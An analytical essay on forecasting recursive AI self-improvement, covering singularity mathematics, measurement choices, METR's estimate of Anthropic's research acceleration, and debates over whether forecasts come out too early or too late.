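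Both conditions must hold, and exceeding one by a huge margin cannot make up for narrowly missing the other. In the first of Ord's two example loops, the nth trip takes a time of 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. A never becomes infinite in the first loop, because the times 1/n have no finite total, but it does in the second.

The example also shows that the distinction can matter little in practice, because the loop without a singularity is the more explosive one by any practical standard. If both loops start from A = 1, the first, which has no singularity, completes four trips by time 2.1, and A then has 620 digits. The second reaches infinity at about time 101, but A is still only about 460 one unit of time earlier.

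The theorem concerns generation times, but forecasters usually report doubling times. A doubling time combines how long a loop takes with how much it achieves, so it can shrink towards zero while the loop's length stays the same. If each step in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes six months, the doubling times are about 6, 3.8, 2.1 and 1.1 months. Someone who fitted a power law to those four doubling times would wrongly predict that the sequence becomes infinite in finite time. Rising growth rates don't establish a singularity either. If A grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, 30 in the one after and so on, it would grow by a factor of about 310 in a year but never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

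### Delays, floors and ceilings

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without breaking growth into steps. They keep the smooth equation but assume that a discovery helps the research workforce only after a company has deployed it, which takes a fixed time D. Research effort today then depends on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

Any fixed delay of D months, however short, removes the singularity. During the first D months, the size of the workforce depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite. When ideas keep getting harder to find, a finite workforce can raise A only by a finite amount in that time. The workforce is therefore finite for the next D months too, and so on.

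A grows very fast instead of becoming infinite. In the long run, its logarithm is multiplied by r every D months. With a delay of three months and the value of r that Chan and colleagues use, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once A is growing this way, a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain about half a year later, and a trillionfold gain about half a year after that.

A three-month delay also changes the early years. Suppose growth starts at the same 0.154 a month, after three months in which the software did not improve. After 16.65 months, when A would be infinite without the delay, it is only about ten times its starting value. A thousandfold improvement takes about 33 months instead of 15.5. Li and colleagues point out that their result covers only systems in which all the feedback passes through the delay, so their proof would not apply if AI could also improve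 itself through some instantaneous channel.

A fixed delay may be too pessimistic, since faster AI could shorten training and testing. Ord accepts that generation times may fall a long way but thinks it highly unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that each loop doubles A, the first takes six months, and each later loop takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no lower limit, A becomes infinite after 60 months. If no loop can be shorter than one month, A doubles monthly from about month 50 and has risen 134 millionfold by month 60. With a floor of three months, it has risen about 65,000-fold by then. The early loops are identical in all three cases, which diverge later because of the floor, and a smooth power law has no term for that floor.

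Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at human speed at first, then growth would accelerate as automation shortened the self-improvement loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would finally flatten out as AI neared some ceiling. A singular equation could describe the accelerating phase well but become wrong when the loop stopped shrinking, long before AI neared the limits of intelligence.

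The ceiling raises another problem with power laws. In a power law, falling returns slow progress but never stop it, which is a property of the equation and not a finding about research. A modeller can produce a ceiling by subtracting a small term, as in the equation for logistic growth, which describes an animal population that fills its habitat:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The extra term reduces growth by only 1 per cent when A is 1 per cent of the ceiling K, so a modeller who left it out would hardly notice the difference. It stops growth when A reaches K.

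Nobody knows where the ceiling for AI is, and it could differ from one intelligence explosion to another. Ord objects to the common assumption that an explosion would continue until AI reached the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. An AI might also lack training data for some skills, or the system that starts the explosion might have a weakness that stalls progress much earlier.

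These results affect how to read any forecast that dates a singularity, the point at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors of the economy, where progress in one sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, they automate software research completely and other sectors by 5 per cent, and a singularity follows within six years. If all the feedback in that economy took at least some minimum time, however short, there would never be a singularity. Growth might still be extraordinary, and the simulation is better evidence for that than for the date of a singularity.

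### What A measures

All these equations need a measure of intelligence, A, but researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Some count the tasks a system can do. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so a system that needs less data to reach the same level is more intelligent. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need to decide how far apart the ranks are.

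The same progress in chess can be reported as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who never improves rise exponentially, by 78 per cent a year. The Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of the odds, and neither scale is the true one.

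Taking logarithms changes some conclusions about self-improvement and leaves others alone.

| Equation for A | How A grows | How log A grows |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | exponentially | in a straight line |
| dA/dt = A log A | faster than exponentially | exponentially |
| dA/dt = A² | to infinity at a finite date | to infinity at the same date |

Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale, but whether it is singular does not, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Growth before the singularity can still look very different on the two scales. In the last row, if A starts at 1, it reaches a million when a millionth of the time to the singularity is left, while its natural logarithm reaches only 13.8.

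Squaring the measure has a milder effect. If a modeller tracks A² instead of A, the starting growth rate g doubles and ε halves, so the date of infinity, 1/(εg), doesn't change. The sign of ε is therefore more meaningful than its size, and values of ε from two studies are comparable only if both measure progress in the same way.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Many measures of AI are not similar in this sense. Engineers often describe a machine by the average time it runs before it fails. Suppose that an AI system's chance of failing in each hour of work starts at 1 per cent and falls steadily to zero over ten months. The average time before it fails starts at 100 hours, reaches 200 after five months, 1,000 after nine months and 10,000 three days before the end, and then becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, like the population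 forecast of 1960, but the system has only gone from rarely failing at a certain kind of work to never failing at it.

Physicists have had the same trouble with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations gave an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, provided they are the kind METR tests. The system could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and a better system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. METR also says it cannot estimate horizons beyond about 16 hours, which is how long the longest tasks in its test take a person. Ord adds that a longer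 time horizon does not in itself make the loop faster, so it seems unlikely to push generation times towards zero.

The AI Futures Project may therefore be right that time horizons must eventually accelerate towards infinity, but we could infer little from that about how far other abilities will rise. This problem affects the Project's simulation less than it might seem, because the simulation uses the time horizon only to predict the automation of coding, which is close to what METR tests.

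Growth equations in which A is software efficiency avoid the vagueness of intelligence as a measure but have a similar problem. A could go to infinity in the model while AI stayed below human level at some kinds of work. Recent systems have learned much of what they can do from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord points out that even with unlimited efficiency, such systems might do badly in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the results.

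### One doubling time and several dates

Even after a modeller has settled on the equation, the measure and the value of ε, a phrase as simple as "software doubles every four and a half months" leaves room for choice. Li and colleagues show that it can mean at least three things when growth is speeding up:

- At its starting speed, with no compounding, A would gain its own size in 4.5 months. This reading is natural if progress comes in sudden doublings that arrive every 4.5 months on average, because the expected gain per month is then A/4.5.
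- A would double in 4.5 months if its starting growth rate stayed constant and the gains compounded.
- A really does double in the first 4.5 months, and the acceleration during that time contributes to the doubling.

The table works out each reading with ε at 0.39. All times are in months.

| Meaning of 4.5 months | Starting growth rate | First doubling takes | Nine doublings take | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
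| Gain of its own size at starting speed | 22.2% a month | 2.7 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Doubling at a constant growth rate | 15.4% a month | 3.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Actual first doubling | 13.5% a month | 4.5 | 17.3 | 19.0 |

Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold acceleration in roughly seventeen months by adding up the lengths of nine doublings, which together raise the pace of progress about elevenfold. They take 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling. Under either of the other readings of that figure, the same data and the same ε would put the tenfold acceleration two to seven months earlier.

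The figure describes recent progress, so 4.5 months might also be the length of the doubling that has just ended. The next would then take 3.4 months, and infinity would be 14.5 months away. The choice of reading shifts the date less than the uncertainty about ε does, since lowering ε to 0.2 roughly doubles the wait. But a forecaster who varies ε in a simulation will report the resulting range of dates, while the reading of the doubling time is usually fixed in the code, so the range leaves out that uncertainty.

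Forecasts also depend on the assumed size of each advance. Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, and more often as software improves. In their model, this randomness affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. If each idea improves software by 1 per cent, the model reaches infinity in 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 per cent of cases. The range is 9.7 to 31.9 months if each idea doubles the software's quality, and 6.9 to 57 months if each makes it ten times better. Average early growth, in percentage terms, is the same in all three cases. They say that the size of an idea has no direct counterpart in the data, so a modeller has to choose it.

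### Whether the infinity matters

Ord defends singular equations by arguing that they could describe most of the improvement in AI before they fail, which is a fair reply to much of this. The same defence makes Ord's theorem less important, because the theorem sorts processes by what happens after infinitely many loops. Ord hopes the categories will still be useful for finite processes, as similar categories are in computer science, where researchers classify algorithms by their speed on inputs of unlimited size although every real input is finite.

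Whether that hope is justified depends on the question. If a government wants to know whether software could improve a thousandfold within two years, the power law and the logarithmic equation both give yes, at about 15 and 22 months. The equation with a three-month delay gives no, at 33 months. If the government instead wants to know when the pace of progress will have risen tenfold, the first two equations differ by almost two years. For either question, a forecaster can calculate the times for the equations without a delay by putting a finite upper limit on the integral in the blow-up condition. Comparing those times shows how much the answer depends on the functional form, which reporting only that r is above 1 does not.

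In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". But Ord does not conclude from the mathematics that automated research would be safe or slow. Suppose that AI would follow the curve A(t) without automation, and that automation makes everything happen ten times as fast, giving A(10t). The new curve has the same shape and no singularity. Each year would still bring a decade of progress, and software that used to double every four and a half months would double every two weeks.

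## Whether early data can show which model is right

A company whose software doubled every two weeks would know that its research had sped up, but not whether growth was heading for infinity. The blow-up condition depends on how fast A grows at every level, including those the company has not yet reached and has no data for. Suppose growth follows the power law with ε at 0.39 and a starting rate of 0.154 a month. A reaches 100 times its starting value after 13.9 months and becomes infinite 2.8 months later. If the growth rate instead stops rising once A reaches 100 times its starting value, A is only about 1,300 times its starting value when the first curve becomes infinite, and it remains finite at all later times. The two cases are identical for the first 13.9 months, so no measurement from that period could distinguish them.

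Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the rate at which new ideas arrive eventually levels off, growth can't become infinite, however explosive it looked at first. Early data could still answer the narrower question of whether progress is accelerating at all, and Li and colleagues calculate how much data that would take.

### Improvements that arrive by chance

The calculation uses the previous section's model, in which separate improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 0.1 if it makes software 10 per cent better. A long wait does not make the next improvement more likely to come soon. Improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε, so each one multiplies that rate by (1 + h)^ε. The date of infinity is the sum of infinitely many random waits, each shorter on average than the last, so the model gives a probability distribution over dates instead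 of a single date.

If every improvement doubles the software and ε is 0.39, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. They add up to 19 months, and the 90 per cent range for the total is 9.7 to 31.9 months, as in the previous section.

As the date approaches, this range narrows in months but not as a proportion of the time left, because after each improvement the remaining waits follow the same pattern as the original series, with every wait shortened by the same factor. After five doublings, the expected time left is 4.9 months, with a 90 per cent range from 2.5 to 8.3. The top of the range is still 3.3 times the bottom, as it was at the start. This holds even for a forecaster who knows ε and h perfectly, and improvements of unequal size make the date even less predictable.

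A government that needs twelve months to put safeguards in place, and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the date of infinity, has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the first day, so starting immediately gives only an 86 per cent chance of finishing in time.

### How many improvements an ideal observer needs

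Li and colleagues then imagine an observer who watches improvements arrive and must choose between two explanations. Either the arrival rate is constant, which means steady exponential growth, or it rises by the same percentage with every improvement. The observer sees n waits and decides once. For small improvements, the smallest n that keeps both kinds of mistake rare is

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

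Here ℓ equals ε log(1 + h), with the natural logarithm, and is roughly the fraction by which each improvement raises the arrival rate. The value of z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. A normally distributed quantity falls more than z standard deviations above its mean with that probability, so z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5 per cent.

The powers in the formula come from how evidence accumulates. An observer learns very little from a single wait, but the arrival rates predicted by the two explanations move further apart with every improvement, and by the kth they differ by about kℓ on a logarithmic scale. The evidence grows with the sum of the squared differences, which is about ℓ²n³/3 after n improvements. For the required accuracy this sum has to reach 4z², and solving for n gives the formula.

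If each improvement is 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × log 1.1, or about 0.037, and the formula gives 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29 improvements. By then software is about 16 times better than at the start, and 66 per cent of the expected time to infinity has passed. The exact calculation gives 30, as the table shows.

| Size of each improvement | n from the formula | Exact n | Rise in A by then | Expected months until then | Expected months left (90% range) |
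|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 8 | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

Small improvements let an observer tell sooner which model is right, because there are more of them to count. With steps of 1 per cent, the observer can tell when only 40 per cent of the expected time has passed, whereas with doublings the observer can't tell until the pace of progress has risen more than tenfold.

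Real observers would do worse, because this observer knows the original arrival rate, the day acceleration would have begun and the exact value of ε to test for. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that an observer who did not know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is 10 per cent, that means about 45 improvements, by which point software is over 70 times better and four-fifths of the expected time has passed. If the observer knows only that ε would be positive, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because over any given period a small enough ε looks like steady growth.

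The ideal observer also sees every idea as it arrives. Li and colleagues use the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 to illustrate how hard that is. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. A real observer would have to decide whether a manuscript or a family counts as one idea, and whether to count it on release or after others have checked it.

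Ruling out steady growth would still leave several possible accelerating curves. The logarithmic equation from the previous section also accelerates, but it never reaches infinity. If it starts with the same growth rate and acceleration as the power law, a similar calculation shows that an observer would need roughly 55 improvements of 10 per cent to tell the two apart. By then, software would be nearly 200 times better, and about 87 per cent of the power law's expected time to infinity would have passed.

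### Why the average wait can be infinite

Uncertainty about ε can make the average wait infinite, even for a forecaster who is certain that growth will reach infinity at a finite date. The wait is 1/(εg), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If the forecaster is certain that ε is positive and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.78, the median wait is still 16.65 months. The chance of waiting longer than t months is about 8.3/t, which comes to 14 per cent for five years, 7 per cent for ten years and 0.7 per cent for a century. Waits of one to ten years add 19 months to the average. Waits of ten to a hundred years are ten times rarer but ten times longer, so they add another 19 months, as does every further factor of ten, and the total has no limit.

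Li and colleagues get similar figures from one of the published ranges for r, about 0.7 to 2.1. This range gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years. Collecting data reduces the chance of a very long wait, but the average wait remains infinite as long as ε could be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster should therefore report the median and the range instead of an average date.

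### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Nobody outside an AI company can directly observe new research ideas as they emerge there. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks from mid-August. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment for the assessment.

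The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

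The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data alone are therefore consistent with both almost no acceleration and almost a tripling. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

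Whether the rise looks like a lasting change of speed or a single jump also depends on which AI models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump in capabilities, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise progress at the old rate. METR could also use scores from unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and they make a lasting change more plausible. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that companies publish no systematic data on how much AI is speeding up their research, so outsiders can usually use only the public models.

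METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If computing power supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the industry, and kept growing at the same rate, then software supplied all the extra progress. To make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, software would have had to improve at 2.8 times its earlier pace.

It is less clear how much of this acceleration comes from feedback. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic says that human research produced the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that it interviewed the people involved but could not publish the details. A large advance from human research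 could raise the measured pace for months without any feedback loop.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which was perhaps the most useful part of the report for working out when growth might slow. METR reported no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

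METR said the estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and so is a poor baseline. METR said it may also be too low because some growth rates rose again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

The evidence still changed some minds. The METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the evidence was too imprecise for how Anthropic was using such numbers. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators, but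 the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### Two futures for a doubled pace

Even a perfectly measured doubling of the growth rate would do little to show what happens next. Suppose a company hands its research over to AI, which at once doubles the growth rate of its software from 0.154 to 0.308 a month. The company adds no more chips or staff. If ε is 0.39, progress keeps accelerating and reaches infinity after about eight months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1, ε is −0.4, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find, returning to its old pace after about eight months.

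Three months after the handover, software would be improving at 3.1 times the old pace in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes nearly every value between the two.

The futurist Ramez Naam expects something closer to the second case. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects it to do so autonomously one day. But he calculates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also place the loop below that threshold, but much closer to it. They estimate that productivity rises 9 per cent per index point, when 15 per cent is needed.

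Naam's case rests partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. Their time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the earlier months. AI 2027 had forecast 11 hours for July, 44 times as long. A rule of thumb from Epoch AI, which converts benchmark scores into time horizons, gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

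The gap is large, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. OpenAI's record counts any task where a person stepped in as one the model did not complete alone, although the model might have finished some of these tasks without help. Li and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's staff were handing over more complex work as the year went on. If a 15-minute task in July was harder than one in January, a flat time horizon could hide real improvement.

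METR's result is also compatible with a short time horizon for unaided work, because its interviewees said AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people. Naam's figures are better evidence about when AI could run the loop alone. He notes that in Anthropic's chart of its own research, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of tasks but completes none autonomously. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Naam relies on the level AI has reached and Todd on how fast that level is rising, and a few months of data fit both readings.

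### Twelve times, eight times or twice

Estimates for a single company can differ by a factor of six. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the pace of model improvement, METR estimates a factor of about two.

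All three could be roughly right, because they describe different parts of the loop. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs and other waiting that AI can't shorten. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. The real shares are unknown, so this example doesn't confirm METR's figure, but it shows that staff could be right about their own work even if the company speeds up far less.

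Some of the larger numbers are probably too high even as measures of productivity. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies that coding agents at least double a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

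Self-reports are also hard to interpret, because people can finish tasks much faster without producing work that is worth much more to their team. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey of AI users. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

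Experiments avoid these problems in principle, by giving some people AI and withholding it from others. METR's first trial, which used data from early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the next trial failed to give a reliable answer. As AI became more useful, it became harder to find developers willing to work without it for comparison. Many refused to take part, and those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long a given task had taken.

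Industry totals can also mislead because they can speed up when the mix of companies changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company grew faster than before.

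### Measurements that would help

To estimate r from a speed-up, a forecaster has to know how much research effort caused it. Suppose that a company's software used to become three times as efficient each year and now becomes nine times as efficient. If its effective research effort, counting both people and AI, also grew ninefold over the year, r is about 1. If effort grew only fivefold, r is about 1.4 and full automation could set off an explosion. If it grew 27-fold, r is about 0.67 and progress would fade without more inputs. (These ratios are approximate, because neither growth rate has been steady.)

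Those inputs are what companies do not publish. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on three quantities:

- the share of research that AI has automated;
- the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI;
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced.

Some available figures are easily mistaken for measures of effort. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures running time, not how much useful research the agents did. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding a better training method.

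Different gaps in the evidence require different data. Dated scores for unreleased models would help to separate a single jump from a lasting change of speed, as they did for METR. Generation times would show whether each cycle of improvement is getting shorter or only producing larger gains. Choosing computing budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would show how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Few developers will now give up AI altogether, but a trial could give some teams the newest model and others last year's, which would at least measure how much the latest improvement adds.

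Most of this information is commercially valuable, and McCandlish's argument for redaction applies to it, since data that reveal what makes the loop strong could help a rival strengthen its own. Growth rates of effort and output would be less useful to a rival than the methods behind them. A company could let an outside evaluator check the underlying records and publish only those rates, which would be enough to recalculate r each year.

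## Whether unmodelled factors push a forecast in a known direction

Better data from AI companies would help forecasters estimate r, but r covers only the factors in the equation. Forecasters can still correct for omitted factors if these mostly push the forecast in the same direction. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in an online chat about whether they do.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself. Ngo said that even a good abstraction becomes messier when applied to the real world. In particular, he thought Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had strong arguments that AI would make substantial progress before self-improvement took over.

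Yudkowsky agreed that deep learning had surprised him. But he thought a forecaster learns very little from the truism that the world is messy, unless they can predict from the messiness alone which way other variables will move. Ngo thought they can, because messiness predictably makes high-level abstractions apply less well.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a company that prepares to serve a million users but fails much earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. Its theory about serving a million users may still have been right. He saw deep learning as a similar case. In 2008 few people talked about getting results by running a program on 10,000 specialised chips. When that worked, AI gained powerful abilities without improving itself. Yudkowsky's argument had been about how much further an AI would go once it was already capable, and he considered that argument still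 correct. It had addressed the wrong subject, and he thought forecasters should learn a different lesson from that than from an error in the argument itself.

Ngo answered that a forecast built on such an argument has a hidden premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that the whole argument is incorrect if this premise is false. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo then claimed that anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, but not what it was, should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject. Yudkowsky asked why the surprise should affect that part of the model in particular.

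Both men had a point, because they were talking about different quantities. Ngo was right about how likely a mechanism is to decide the outcome, since an extra premise cannot raise that probability. If an argument has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and there is an independent 70 per cent chance that nothing else intervenes, the mechanism has a 56 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. But most forecasts of recursive self-improvement are dates, and a weaker mechanism does not by itself make a date earlier or later. Deep learning made self-improvement less important to the AI progress of the 2010s, but made that progress faster than Hanson had argued it would be. Yudkowsky blamed himself for concentrating on Hanson's objections instead of asking how reality might differ from his own view in either direction.

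### Missing steps and missing routes

An omission can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on where the missing factor fits in the process. If AI has to pass through several steps in turn, an omitted step can only make the true date later. If several routes lead to the same result, an omitted route can only make it earlier, because the fastest route sets the date. Suppose a model contains a single route with three one-year steps, and so predicts a wait of three years. If it missed a fourth one-year step, the wait is four years. If it missed a separate route that takes two years, the wait is two years, whether the first route has three steps or four.

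A forecaster who always adjusts towards later dates implicitly assumes that people overlook necessary steps more often than faster routes. That assumption is reasonable for a building project, where the planners know how to do the work but forget steps such as getting permits. It is less clearly reasonable for AI research, where thousands of people are looking for shortcuts.

### Forecasts that came out too early

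Eli Lifland has made the clearest case for later dates. In 2025 his AI 2027 simulation gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his all-things-considered forecast, which adjusted for what the model left out, was 2030. He made this adjustment by instinct, because he expected the model to have flaws that nobody had found yet. At the end of 2025 he wrote that 2030 looked more right.

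By then his group had built its new model. With every input at its median, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerate and in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new one put it in December 2031, three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference by cause.

| What changed | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
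| AI speeds up research less before it can replace programmers | about 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as labour | about 1 year |

All four changes delay the date, which fits Lifland's instinct, but only some of them correct an omission. The old model left out the chips that experiments use. Its makers also assumed, without noticing, that software never gets harder to improve, and correcting this accounts for part of the two-year delay in the second row. The rest came from correcting a programming mistake and an optimistic choice about how AI's help would grow. The other two rows replace numbers that the group now thinks were wrong. Factors that the old model left out therefore explain between one and three of the five years.

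Lifland made a similar adjustment to the new model, moving its median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His two main reasons were unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He said the new model needed less correction because the group had tested it better.

A milestone predicted to be three years away can come at most three years early, but it can come decades late, which gives some support to later dates. If the true wait is equally likely to be half the prediction (1.5 years) or twice it (six years), the average wait is 3.75 years, even though the milestone is as likely to come early as late. This justifies a longer tail of late dates, but not Lifland's adjustment, which moved the median.

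Other evidence from 2025 also favoured caution. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon, at a 50 per cent success rate, by August of that year, but it did not. Time horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, so progress was faster than before but well short of the fastest case. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had publicly lengthened his forecast, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AI with general human-level abilities would not arrive in 2027 or at any time during Donald Trump's second term. He treated a change in one forecaster's median as though it settled the matter.

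### Forecasts that came out too late

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s erred in the other direction. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, then worked out when companies could afford it. The median estimate was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 per cent a year when it turned out to be about 200 per cent.

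Cotra adjusted for what the data left out, but the adjustment made the error worse. The main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards human-level AI would be slower, because researchers could not aim directly at a machine nobody had built, as they could at a narrow benchmark, and because the machine might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra therefore assumed a longer halving time. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

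| Basis | Halving time | Gain in efficiency over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet study | 16 months | 180 times |
| Cotra's estimate | about 32 months | 14 times |
| Later measurements | under 8 months | 59,000 times |

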